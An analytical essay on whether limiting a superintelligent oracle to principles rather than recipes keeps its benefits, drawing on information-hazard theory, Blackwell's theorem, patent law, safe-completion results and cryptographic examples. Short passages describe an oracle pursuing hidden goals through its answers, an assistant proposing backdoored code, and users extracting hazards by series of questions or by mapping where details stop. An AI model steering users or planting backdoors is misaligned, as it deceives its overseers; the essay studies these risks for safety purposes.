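# Which hoped-for uses of a superintelligent oracle need principles rather than recipes

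## Oracles, the benefits claimed for them, and the rule of giving principles only

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave an early account, still cited, in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a machine well above human ability would have great power to steer the future, possibly towards flawed goals, and that making such a machine safe in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. A machine that only answers questions looked like a narrower problem. After examining various methods of control, they judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

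Some of the danger comes from the oracle itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that users act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals of its own could pursue them through what it tells people. An oracle that maximised its long-run accuracy, for instance, might favour answers that make the world easier to predict. Even a pure predictor can face several possible forecasts, each of which would come true if people heard it, so the forecast it gives in effect determines what happens.

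Even if developers solved all of these problems and the oracle gave honest, correct answers with no agenda, somebody could still ask it how to start an epidemic. One proposal is to let the oracle state general principles but withhold working instructions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the hoped-for benefit would remain, which may differ between a tax forecast and a cancer drug.

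*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), informally describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. It adds that such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. If a disease has no cure, a superintelligent oracle that withholds details has not deprived anyone of one. An answer that gives only the principle should therefore be compared with a complete answer from the same oracle. The *retained share* is the part of the complete answer's added value that remains when the oracle gives only the principle.

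### True answers that do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He classifies hazards by the form the information takes, using "data hazard" for specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification.

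Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. He writes that this may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, because the developer can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows it can be done, and trying to copy it becomes more promising. Bostrom adds a third form, the attention hazard, which can arise when the facts are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points out the potent ones shortens the search.

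A rule that limits the oracle's answers to principles is well suited to data hazards. It does much less about idea hazards and attention hazards, because a principle is itself an idea, and a reader who gets it from a confident superintelligent source also learns that it works. At most, the rule removes the part of the danger that lies in details. Bostrom does not estimate how large that part is. He catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm but leaves open how common or serious each one is.

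### Principle and recipe

A *principle* here means a general statement of what is true or why something works, without the steps, quantities or designs needed to do it. A *recipe* is an answer detailed enough for a competent person to carry out without discovering anything further.

Bread illustrates the difference between a principle and a recipe. The principle is that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, that the proteins in wet, kneaded wheat flour form a stretchy mesh that holds the gas, and that the oven's heat expands the bubbles and then sets the mesh around them. The recipe is to mix 500 grams of strong white flour with 7 grams of dried yeast, 10 grams of salt and 325 grams of lukewarm water, knead for ten minutes, cover the dough and leave it in a warm room for about an hour until it doubles, shape it, leave it another forty minutes, and bake it at 220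 °C for about half an hour, until the base sounds hollow when tapped.

Someone who has only the principle of making bread must find out how much yeast to use, how long to wait, and that boiling water kills the yeast. *Completion* is this work of getting from a principle to a working result, with its cost, delay and chance of failure. For bread, it means perhaps a week of bad loaves, but the length of a principle doesn't indicate how long its completion will take. The principle of vaccination is just as short: exposure to a weakened germ prepares the immune system for the real one. Completing it includes finding a way to weaken the germ, settling the dose, and running trials to show that the vaccine protects people without making them ill. That can take many years and can fail at any stage.

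Some answers fall between a principle and a recipe, such as "About one part of yeast to seventy of flour, and keep it warm." Whoever applies the rule has to choose a cut-off between the two, and small shifts in it may matter a good deal, because in many subjects most of the practical value comes from a few numbers.

The safety of giving only principles also depends on readers having to work out the missing details themselves. Withholding details prevents harm without losing much of the benefit only if that work stops dangerous readers but not the ones the oracle is meant to help. The rule does well when the readers are a hospital research group, which has laboratories, money and legal access to materials, and a lone poisoner, who mostly has none of these. But a state weapons programme has all three, which makes it quite close to Bostrom's prepared developer, and the rule would probably do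 little more than delay it.

### What people hope to ask

Someone might ask an oracle how a tax rise would affect government revenue, or how doctors could cure every case of tuberculosis. The tax question calls for a prediction, because the asker already has an action in mind and wants to know its effects. The tuberculosis question is a problem: the asker has a goal and needs an action that would achieve it.

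Predictions are probably less risky to know than solutions to problems. A forecast about a tax concerns one country over a few years, and it helps a finance minister choose better among things she could already do. A solution provides a new ability that works for anyone who copies it, including people with aims that the first asker never had. A principles-only rule also has less to remove from predictions. "Revenue would rise by about two per cent" contains a quantity, but that quantity isn't part of any instructions.

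The case for relaxing the principles-only rule for predictions is stronger for a single question than for a long series. "Would this compound kill the tuberculosis bacterium without harming the patient?" asks for a prediction, but asking it about a million compounds amounts to searching for a cure. Someone looking for a poison could use the same method, proposing candidates until the oracle answers yes, without ever asking for a recipe. An operator who relaxed the rule for predictions would therefore have to monitor each user's series of questions as well as each answer.

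### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal in the same line is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. The system, which the group described that year, would have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions with probabilities, averaging over those theories. The group expects the system to be used mainly to speed up science, including medicine, to act as a guardrail on other AI systems, and to help researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

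The scientific use is a cycle, and it turns the series-of-predictions trick into a method. The system holds a probability distribution over competing theories T. For a candidate experiment it draws a theory from that distribution, draws an outcome Y that the theory would lead one to expect, and takes the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under that theory than on average across all of them. Averaged over many draws, this gives the information gain of the experiment,

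I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about which theory is right before the experiment and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that one expects to remain after it. A generator then proposes experiments with high information gain, people carry them out, and the results join the data for the next round. No part of this requires an AI that acts in the world, which is the authors' point. It does require an AI that hands over experiments in enough detail for people to perform. The theories would count as principles and the experiments as recipes, or something very near, so a strict principles-only rule would leave the scientists with half of the cycle and the job of designing the other half themselves.

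As a guardrail, the system examines an action that another AI proposes. It considers the plausible readings of a safety requirement, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Its output is only a probability and a decision to allow or block the action, so the rule of giving principles only would remove almost nothing.

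An oracle's help with future AI would consist of answering two questions that Bengio and colleagues pose: whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. The answer to the first question could be a principle, but the answer to the second is a design. Bengio and colleagues stress trust here because an untrustworthy assistant might propose code with back doors that its users could not detect.

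Work on the programme since then has been mostly theoretical. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do), and propose to pursue the first while limiting the other two. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed in the summer with a formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the predictor so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all, by never letting the real-world consequences of its answers count as a reward. They contrast this with older work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Their main theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at C × R, where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any given level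 of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction. They argue that both should be small, but their argument rests on assumptions about training that experiments have yet to test.

The list of benefits has stayed broad. The 2026 paper names forecasting, hypothesis generation, scientific work and the guardrail. LawZero (2025) mentioned drug discovery when announcing a grant from the Gates Foundation, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions discoveries in medicine, climate change, cybersecurity and AI safety. These are expectations about a system that does not yet exist in full. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an openly enthusiastic magazine piece from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

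Bengio and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover human misuse. Even if every assumption held, a malicious user could still put the resulting honest predictor to harmful use. Their design does include a layer between the predictor and the user, which withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold. To take invented numbers, if the chance of harm were 1% with silence and 2% with the answer, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7 in natural logarithms, and the operator would have to decide whether that is too much.

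This gate gives the user either the prediction or a symbol that means "no prediction". A principles-only rule is a setting in between. It resembles an existing method, OpenAI's "safe-completions", which trains chatbots to give partial answers where a full one would be risky. The rule could be combined with the same kind of gate, so that when the full answer fails the test, the system tries the principle before withholding an answer. For such questions the rule adds benefit, since the user would otherwise get no answer. It reduces benefit only where the operator would otherwise have released everything.

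### Blanket and targeted rules

How often that happens depends on which subjects the rule covers. A *blanket* rule covers all of them, so the baker gets no quantities, the tuberculosis researcher gets no molecule and the programmer gets no code, however harmless the request. A *targeted* rule covers only hazardous subjects, such as pathogens, weapons and attacks on computer systems. Most of the uses listed above would then lose nothing. The losses would fall on *dual-use* knowledge, which serves both protective and harmful purposes. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to know how a dangerous virus evades the immune system, which an attacker would also like to know. An estimate of how much the rule would take away therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

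On these grounds, the targeted version is probably better for most purposes. But it requires a person or system to sort questions by hazard before the oracle answers them, which may be hard with a superintelligent oracle. In the autumn of 1938, a few months before physicists published the discovery of fission, a committee listing dangerous subjects might well have left out the chemistry of uranium under neutron bombardment, which a blanket rule would have covered.

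A targeted rule also reveals which topics are hazardous. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. An oracle that is vague about only one family of compounds draws attention to that family, and a patient user could map the edges of the hazardous region by noting where the details stop. A blanket rule avoids this because the oracle is equally vague about ordinary subjects such as yeast.

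## How to estimate what an answer loses when its details are removed

Nobody has a superintelligent oracle to experiment on, so the retained share for any particular use has to be estimated, usually roughly. A fixed procedure still helps, because the estimator has to write down several separate guesses, and anyone who disagrees with the result can find the guess they dispute.

### Four levels of answer

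The estimator starts by naming the decision that the oracle's answer will serve and who will act on it. For example, a town's old lead pipes might put too much lead in the drinking water at a time when the only known remedy is to dig them up. The town council has to decide whether to start digging this year, while a chemist at the water company wants to know what she could do instead. One answer could serve both, but they need different parts of it.

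The estimator then writes the answer at four levels of detail. The *verdict* is that the town can make its water safe without replacing the pipes. The *principle* is that phosphate in the water reacts with lead on the inside of a pipe and forms a crust that hardly dissolves and keeps the rest of the lead out of the water. The *method* is to add phosphoric acid at the treatment works, hold the water's acidity steady, and test water from people's taps until the lead level stays low. The *full specification* adds the dose in milligrams per litre, the target acidity, the place to inject the acid and the number of taps to test. Under a principles-only rule, the oracle would give only the verdict and the principle.

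For each level, the estimator judges how likely this particular reader is to fill in the missing details, what that would cost and how long it would take. With the principle, the chemist could dig up lengths of old pipe, run water through them at various doses, and find a usable dose within perhaps a year. With only the verdict, she would know that some treatment works but would have to search through everything that can be added to water. She could also go back to the oracle to ask, say, why the lead rose again after a wet winter, and each further principle would make success a bit more likely. An estimate that assumes she works without further help will therefore tend to put her chance of success too low.

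The last step is to put a value on three situations and compute the retained share, R:

R = (value with principle − value with no answer) / (value with full answer − value with no answer)

All three values must be for the same reader. The value with no answer is rarely zero, because the reader would have done something anyway and might eventually have found the answer alone.

### An illustrative calculation

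Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full answer is worth 100 to a research group and having no answer is worth 10. If the group gets only the principle, it has a 60% chance of completing the work. The attempt costs 5 and takes three years, and the result loses 10% of its value each year, perhaps because people keep falling ill in the meantime. If the attempt fails, the group still has the 10 it would have had without an answer.

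After three years a success is worth 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. The value with the principle is then

0.6 × 72.9 + 0.4 × 10 − 5 = 42.7,

and R = (42.7 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 36%. The rule would cost this group nearly two thirds of what the oracle could have added.

Changing one input at a time gives a feel for which guesses matter.

| Change to the example | Retained share |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
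| Completion costs nothing | 42% |
| Completion takes no time | 54% |
| Completion always succeeds | 64% |
| Completion succeeds 30% of the time | 15% |
| Completion takes ten years | 11% |

In this example, the retained share depends mostly on the chance of success and the delay, which are also the hardest inputs to guess. The cost has little effect. An estimator who can only place the chance of success between 30% and 90% gets a retained share between 15% and 57%, and would do better to report that range than its midpoint. Below a chance of about 8%, the attempt would lose value on average, so a sensible group wouldn't start and R would be zero.

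R is higher for a yes-or-no decision. The council only has to choose between digging and waiting, and once it knows that a treatment exists, it can wait. It would do the same if it also knew the dose. It has no missing details to work out, so the chance of success is 100%, the cost and delay are zero, and R is 1. For the chemist working on the same pipes, R is well below 1. A single figure for "water treatment" would hide this difference, which is why the procedure begins with a decision and a person.

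### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about this kind of loss in 1951. It concerns a *garbling*, a signal that someone can produce from another signal alone, by deleting parts of it, merging them or adding noise. A principle is a garbling of the full answer because an editor could produce it by crossing out the details.

Blackwell showed that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original to an ideal decision-maker, whatever the decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) sets out the short half of the proof. A reader given the long answer could cross out the details herself and follow the same plan she would have followed on hearing the short one, so the long answer leaves her at least as well off.

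A little notation shows when the loss is zero. Let W(a, x) be the benefit of taking action a when the oracle's full answer is x, weighted by how likely that answer is. A reader who gets full answers can choose the best action for each x, so her expected benefit is

Σₓ max W(a, x),

where the maximum is over actions. A reader who gets only principles must choose a single action for all the full answers that share a principle P, so hers is

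Σ_P max Σ_{x in P} W(a, x).

The second sum cannot exceed the first. The two are equal, meaning the shorter answer loses nothing, only if each principle has a single action that is best for every full answer it might stand for. If the phosphate principle leaves four equally likely doses, and only the right one works, a chemist who had to pick a dose at once would succeed a quarter of the time. The council would put off the digging in all four cases and lose nothing. In completion, the chemist recovers the missing information through experiments.

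Neither the length of the deleted text nor the amount of information in it is enough to measure the loss. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* notes that the amount of information is not all that matters for this ranking. For example, a dose is only a couple of digits, but it may carry most of an answer's value.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the theorem's converse, that if a signal is not a garbling of its rival, it does better for some decision. An instruction to add so many milligrams of phosphate, with no reason attached, does not contain the principle. It would be more useful than the principle on the day the chemist turns on the pump, but when the town switched to a different river, she might not know how to adjust the dose. Each of the estimator's four levels should therefore include everything in the levels before it. Otherwise the "full" answer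 may be worse for some readers than an earlier level, and R can come out above 1.

Blackwell's result is about one decision-maker. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states it explicitly for "single player decision problems", but the principles-only rule exists because of the other players. A full answer that is worth more to the chemist may also be worth more to a poisoner, and the theorem doesn't account for what the poisoner does to everyone else. R likewise measures only benefits. An operator could repeat the procedure with the feared reader in place of the intended one and compare the two shares.

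The theorem also assumes an ideal reader, who can ignore details effortlessly. Real readers get lost in them, so a minister with twenty minutes may do better with a paragraph of principle than with four hundred pages that include it. But this is a poor argument for the rule, because the oracle could give her the paragraph and put the four hundred pages in an appendix.

### A working standard from patent law

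Judging completion is most of the difficulty, and patent offices have long made a closely related judgement. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for teaching the public how the invention works. American law requires the patent to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, a condition lawyers call *enablement*. *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter in the manual of the American patent office (USPTO), allows a patent to leave some experimentation to the reader, but not an unreasonable amount.

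In deciding what is unreasonable, examiners and courts weigh eight factors from *In re Wands*, a 1988 case about antibodies for detecting hepatitis B:

- how broad the claims are
- the nature of the invention
- what the field already knows
- the skill of an ordinary practitioner
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation remains

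An estimator can use nearly the same list. Predictability mainly affects the reader's chance of finishing, the remaining experimentation mainly affects the cost and delay, and the level of skill mainly describes the reader. In *Wands*, the court reversed the patent office's rejection of the application. The inventors had given considerable direction, practitioners were highly skilled, and all the methods they needed were well known.

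The Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) reached the opposite result. The drug company Amgen had found antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking it. It gave the amino acid sequences of 26 of them but claimed every antibody that does the same job, potentially millions. It offered two procedures for finding the rest. The "roadmap" was to generate a range of antibodies and test which attach to PCSK9, which of those attach in the right place, and which of those block it. "Conservative substitution" was to take an antibody that works, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test the result. The Court unanimously held that these were little more than "two research assignments". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the unpredictability of antibody science was key to the outcome. Researchers could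 not tell without testing whether a given swap would spoil the antibody.

Older cases in the opinion come even closer to a principles-only answer. Samuel Morse, who invented a telegraph, claimed patent rights to the systems he had built and, in his eighth claim, to any use of electric current to print characters at a distance. In 1854 the Supreme Court upheld the claims to his own systems but struck down the eighth. It reasoned that if the eighth claim were valid, Morse would have needed to write only that he had discovered that electromagnetism could print at any distance. That sentence is a principle, and it leaves out the main difficulty, that the current weakened along the wire. Morse overcame this by combining several circuits, each with its own battery.

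Yet a principle can sometimes be enough. In a dispute over electric lamps, two inventors who had made a filament from carbonised paper claimed patent rights over all fibrous and textile materials. Most of these materials did not work, and Thomas Edison sent men across the world for bamboo samples before he found a good one. The Court rejected the broad claim but said it might have been valid if the inventors had disclosed a shared quality that made the materials suitable. Edison's bamboo worked because its fibres ran unusually parallel. A principle such as "use a plant with parallel fibres" would probably have spared him much of the search.

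This suggests testing any principle an oracle might give by asking whether it lets the reader predict which candidates will work. If it does, she may be able to complete the answer quickly. If it only lets her recognise success, as with "an antibody that blocks PCSK9", she may have to make and test a great many candidates that fail, and the retained share will probably be low.

Patent law's standard is too strict for judging an oracle's answer in one respect and too lax in another. Amgen lost because it had not enabled the whole class of antibodies, but a hospital needs only one that works. A reader with a good laboratory might well find one using the roadmap, which was Amgen's own method. The standard is too lax because the USPTO does not require a perfected, commercially viable product or proof that a treatment is completely safe, so a drug can meet it and still fail in patients.

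The estimate should count only the missing details that the answer's reader could not easily supply. Similarly, the USPTO prefers patents to omit what is already well known, and an applicant may leave out a dosage if a skilled reader could find it without undue experimentation.

The test also gives only a yes or a no, not a number, and trained people can disagree about which. In *Wands*, the patent office and the inventors agreed on the data but drew different conclusions from them. For the same reason, estimates of the chance of completion should have wide margins of error.

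### What OpenAI measured

The safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 is probably the nearest thing to a principles-only rule in actual use. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how it works. OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide from the wording of a request whether to comply fully or refuse. Its earlier model o3 gave a complete design for a circuit to ignite fireworks when the request sounded technical, but refused when a slightly reworded version sounded suspicious.

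The new training has two stages. In the first, the model reads a written safety policy along with each request and chooses among a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. OpenAI then trains it to respond in the same way without having the policy in front of it. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. The reward is

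r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that plainly breaks the policy earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps so little. A high-level answer with, say, h = 0.6 and s = 1 beats both. The policy draws its line at answers that would materially lower the barrier to doing harm, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work but no instructions.

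GPT-5 declined to give currents or battery types in response to the fireworks request. It referred the user to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit model written in symbols with no numbers. Such a model is close to a principle in the sense used here.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, using another AI model to grade the answers. They compared o3 with GPT-5, then compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Helpfulness, graded from 1 to 4, also rose. The rise between the two smaller models was small for benign and dual-use requests and more than a full point for malicious ones.

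Human reviewers broadly agreed. On 2,000 requests, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. For the smaller pair of models, the safe-completion model scored 90% on safety, compared with 87% for the other model, and reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

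The biological results are the most relevant to an oracle. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the smaller safe-completion model was as safe as its refusal-trained counterpart and about half a point more helpful. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer, the grader judged the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 is also more capable in other ways, so its safety training may not account for the whole difference. But the drop is consistent with the idea that removing operational detail makes mistakes less dangerous.

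These figures are good evidence that a high-level answer is better than a refusal, but they provide very little information about R, which compares the high-level answer with the full one. Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness only on answers the grader had judged safe. This excluded the cases where a model gave every detail, which would have shown what the user lost without them.

The scale is also an imperfect measure of how much value an answer retains. A bare refusal scores 1, and an answer that has no direct value for the task but teaches the user something about safety scores 2. An answer can therefore gain a whole point while its retained share stays at zero, which may explain some of the large improvement on malicious requests. A score of 3 covers both a partial answer and a useful alternative. The grader also reads only the conversation, but the answer's value in use depends on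 what happens afterwards, such as whether the fireworks go off. Scientists' complaints about restricted models are closer to evidence of lost value, though people who complain are not a random sample.

Everyday questions probably also make the high-level answer look more useful than it would be for a new discovery. GPT-5 could refer the user to the manufacturer's data sheet because one existed. If a superintelligent oracle discovers a new principle, nobody will have published the missing numbers, and finding them will take a research project.

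Later work also addresses the quality of the response. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, aims to keep a model's refusals in place while steering the accompanying text towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Researchers could fairly easily design an experiment to measure R directly. They could take a problem whose known solution few people have heard of, give one group of skilled workers nothing, another the principle and a third the full specification, and compare what each group had achieved after a year. This would be slow and expensive, and it would cover only problems that people had already solved, but even a few such trials would be better than guessing.

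### Signs of a bad estimate

Until somebody runs them, an estimator can at least watch for two mistakes. One is to credit the oracle with a principle that the reader already knew. If the research group in the calculation above had already known the principle, it could have started work without the oracle. Its value with no answer would then be 42.7 instead of 10, the principle would add nothing, and R would be zero instead of 36%. But knowing a principle means more than having heard of it. A chemist with a dozen plausible treatments in mind would gain a great deal from learning which one is right, even though she had already thought of it.

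The other mistake is to call something a principle when it is already the recipe. A retained share close to 1 for a reader who has to make something is a warning sign. Sometimes the share is too high because the estimator left in a detail, such as "phosphate, at about a milligram per litre". In other cases the high share is correct, as it often is in mathematics and algorithms, where a skilled person may need only the idea. The USPTO similarly allows a patent to omit detailed procedures if the description alone is enough. A share that is correctly high is good news for a harmless subject, but for a dangerous one it means that the rule has withheld nothing that mattered.

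## Mathematics and algorithms

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a computer can factor large numbers quickly. Much of today's encryption would fail if it could. The oracle could reply with a *truth value* (yes or no), a *key idea* (a sentence or two on why the answer is yes), a *full proof* (in which a reader can check every step), or an *algorithm* (a procedure that a computer can run on any number). The truth value is a verdict and the key idea is a principle. A proof and an algorithm are both complete answers, but someone who wants an algorithm may have no use for a proof.

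A yes or no answer alone is most useful to people who have already built on a guess. Computer scientists have shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then for many problems no fast method can beat the approximations they already have, unless many other hard problems are easy too. A trustworthy "yes" would settle all of these at once. The key idea of a proof is most useful to specialists, who can often rebuild the proof from it and may find other uses for it. The full proof matters to anyone who doubts the result. An algorithm is useful even to people with no interest in mathematics, such as a haulage company that wants shorter routes or a thief who wants to decrypt other people's messages.

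### When the principle is already the procedure

About 2,300 years ago, Euclid recorded a way to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. It relies on the principle that this number is also the largest that divides both the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller. The principle states a general fact and gives no steps, but a reader can apply it immediately to 391 and 299. Dividing 391 by 299 leaves 92, so the answer is the same as for 299 and 92. Dividing 299 by 92 leaves 23, so it is the same as for 92 and 23. Since 23 divides 92 exactly, the answer is 23.

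A reader can work out everything that Euclid's principle leaves out from the principle itself, in this case with three divisions, and needs no laboratory, materials or licence. A baker who knows only the principle of bread still has to experiment to learn the facts about yeast and flour. A principles-only rule therefore offers much less protection in mathematics and algorithms than in other subjects, because a lone attacker with a laptop has nearly the same equipment as a university department.

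The logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard found an exact link between proofs and programs. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement is a type of data, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces something of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every x there is a y with this property" is a program that takes x and returns a suitable y, along with a proof that y has the property.

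The correspondence applies most directly to *constructive* proofs, which establish that something exists by showing how to make it. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is also a program that produces a new prime from any finite list of primes. The program multiplies the listed primes together, adds one, and takes the smallest divisor of the result that is greater than one. This divisor must be prime, and it cannot be on the list, because dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of one. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031 and the new prime is 59.

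If an oracle gave a constructive proof that anyone can read a certain cipher without the key, the proof would supply a program for doing so. That program might be too slow to be useful, since trying every possible key also counts as a construction, so the proof is as dangerous as an attack only if the program is fast.

Other proofs show that something exists without giving any way to find it. In the game of Chomp, two players take turns eating from a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom-left square is poisoned. A player picks a square and eats it along with the whole block above and to the right of it, and whoever eats the poison loses. On any bar larger than one square, the first player can win. Suppose she starts by eating only the top-right square. If that move wins, she has a winning move. If it doesn't, her opponent has a winning reply, but she could have produced the position after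 that reply with her own opening move, so she still had a winning move. This proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't identify it.

An oracle could publish this whole proof and still withhold everything a player wants. A proof can also show that an algorithm exists without providing it. A theorem about networks by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour implies that there is a fast test for whether a network fits into space without any knotted loops, but it does not supply the test.

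Sometimes a reader has the algorithm and is no better off. The best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equals NP, most encryption is breakable in principle, so an operator might let an oracle announce the result but withhold the algorithm. Readers would already have an algorithm that works if P equals NP, because Leonid Levin described one in 1973.

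Levin's *universal search* runs every possible program side by side. It gives each program a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length, checks whatever the programs put out, and stops at the first correct solution. If the best program for the job is L bits long and needs t steps, the search finds a solution, where one exists, in about

2^L × t

steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^L is enormous, but it stays the same however large the problem grows. So if P equals NP, universal search is already a fast algorithm in the technical sense.

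For a program of only 100 bytes, L is 800 and the factor is nearly 10^241. A computer running at a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. Someone who learned only that P equals NP would therefore have a "fast" algorithm that never finishes in practice. The retained share for an attacker would be close to zero, even though the missing detail might be only a line or two of text.

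### The break of SIKE

How much of a real attack lies in the idea? SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers and based on a 2011 scheme called SIDH. On 5 July 2022, it advanced to the fourth round of a competition for new encryption standards run by NIST, the American standards agency (Castryck and Decru, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, conference slides, 2023). Twenty-five days later, Castryck and Decru's paper *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) showed how to recover the secret key on an ordinary computer.

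The attack on SIKE uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 in pure geometry and number theory. Roughly, the theorem gives a condition under which a geometric object made by joining two curves splits into two curves again. SIKE's users had to publish some extra information with their public keys, which let an attacker use Kani's condition to test guesses about the secret one piece at a time.

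The first version of Castryck and Decru's paper reported that their attack took about 62 minutes on a single processor core for SIKEp434, the weakest of the proposed settings, according to a mailing-list post by Doge Protocol (2022), *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three stronger settings. By the final version, Castryck and Decru had cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes.

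Pope (2022) presented a version of the attack for free mathematical software in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* on 8 August, nine days after the original appeared. Oudompheng and Pope (2022) later described in *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath* how they had worked out explicit formulas for some steps, partly for speed and partly to get around the software's limits. Before the end of August, Luciano Maino, Chloe Martindale and Damien Robert had also published attacks that worked on a wider range of starting curves.

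Nine days is not a fair measure of how long it takes to get from a principle to a finished result, because Castryck and Decru had published working code with their paper. A principles-only oracle in 2015 might have said only that Kani's theorem applies to the extra information SIDH users publish. Both the theorem and the use of that information were in the literature by 2011, but nobody connected them for another eleven years. Given the oracle's statement, a specialist could probably have built the attack in weeks or months. An ordinary thief could not have used the statement directly, but he could have waited for a specialist to publish code.

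The people planning to use SIKE only had to decide whether to adopt it. If they believed the statement "SIKE is insecure", they could decide against it without knowing about Kani's theorem.

### Certifying a result without giving the method

A *zero-knowledge proof* gives a checker convincing grounds to believe a claim while revealing nothing else about why it is true. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024) traces the idea to 1985 and to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students who had been wondering how to prevent cheating at online poker.

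Suppose an oracle claims it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, which can be very hard for a large map. The oracle puts a coloured token on each country and covers every token with a cup. The checker chooses one border and lifts the cups on its two sides to check that the colours differ. The oracle then swaps the three colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, covers the map again, and lets the checker choose another border.

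If the oracle has no valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with ten borders, a checker who picks a border at random therefore has at least a one in ten chance of catching the oracle in each round. The chance that a false claim survives 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Yet the checker sees only a random pair of different colours each round, which she could have produced herself by rolling a die.

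The formal definition is based on this last point. Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, explains the definition in terms of a *simulator*, an efficient program that the checker could use to generate the whole exchange by herself. If she could have done that, she learned nothing new from the exchange. In the digital version, encryption replaces the cups. A computer can turn any claim that has a checkable proof into a puzzle of this kind, so an oracle could show that it has a formal proof of a theorem, below some stated length, without revealing any line of the proof.

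Zero-knowledge proofs have two drawbacks compared with ordinary proofs. They can't be sent in a single message unless the two sides trust some prior setup, and they leave a small chance that a false claim will pass, whereas a false claim has no valid ordinary proof. Goldreich and Oren proved in 1994 that both drawbacks are unavoidable under the standard definition.

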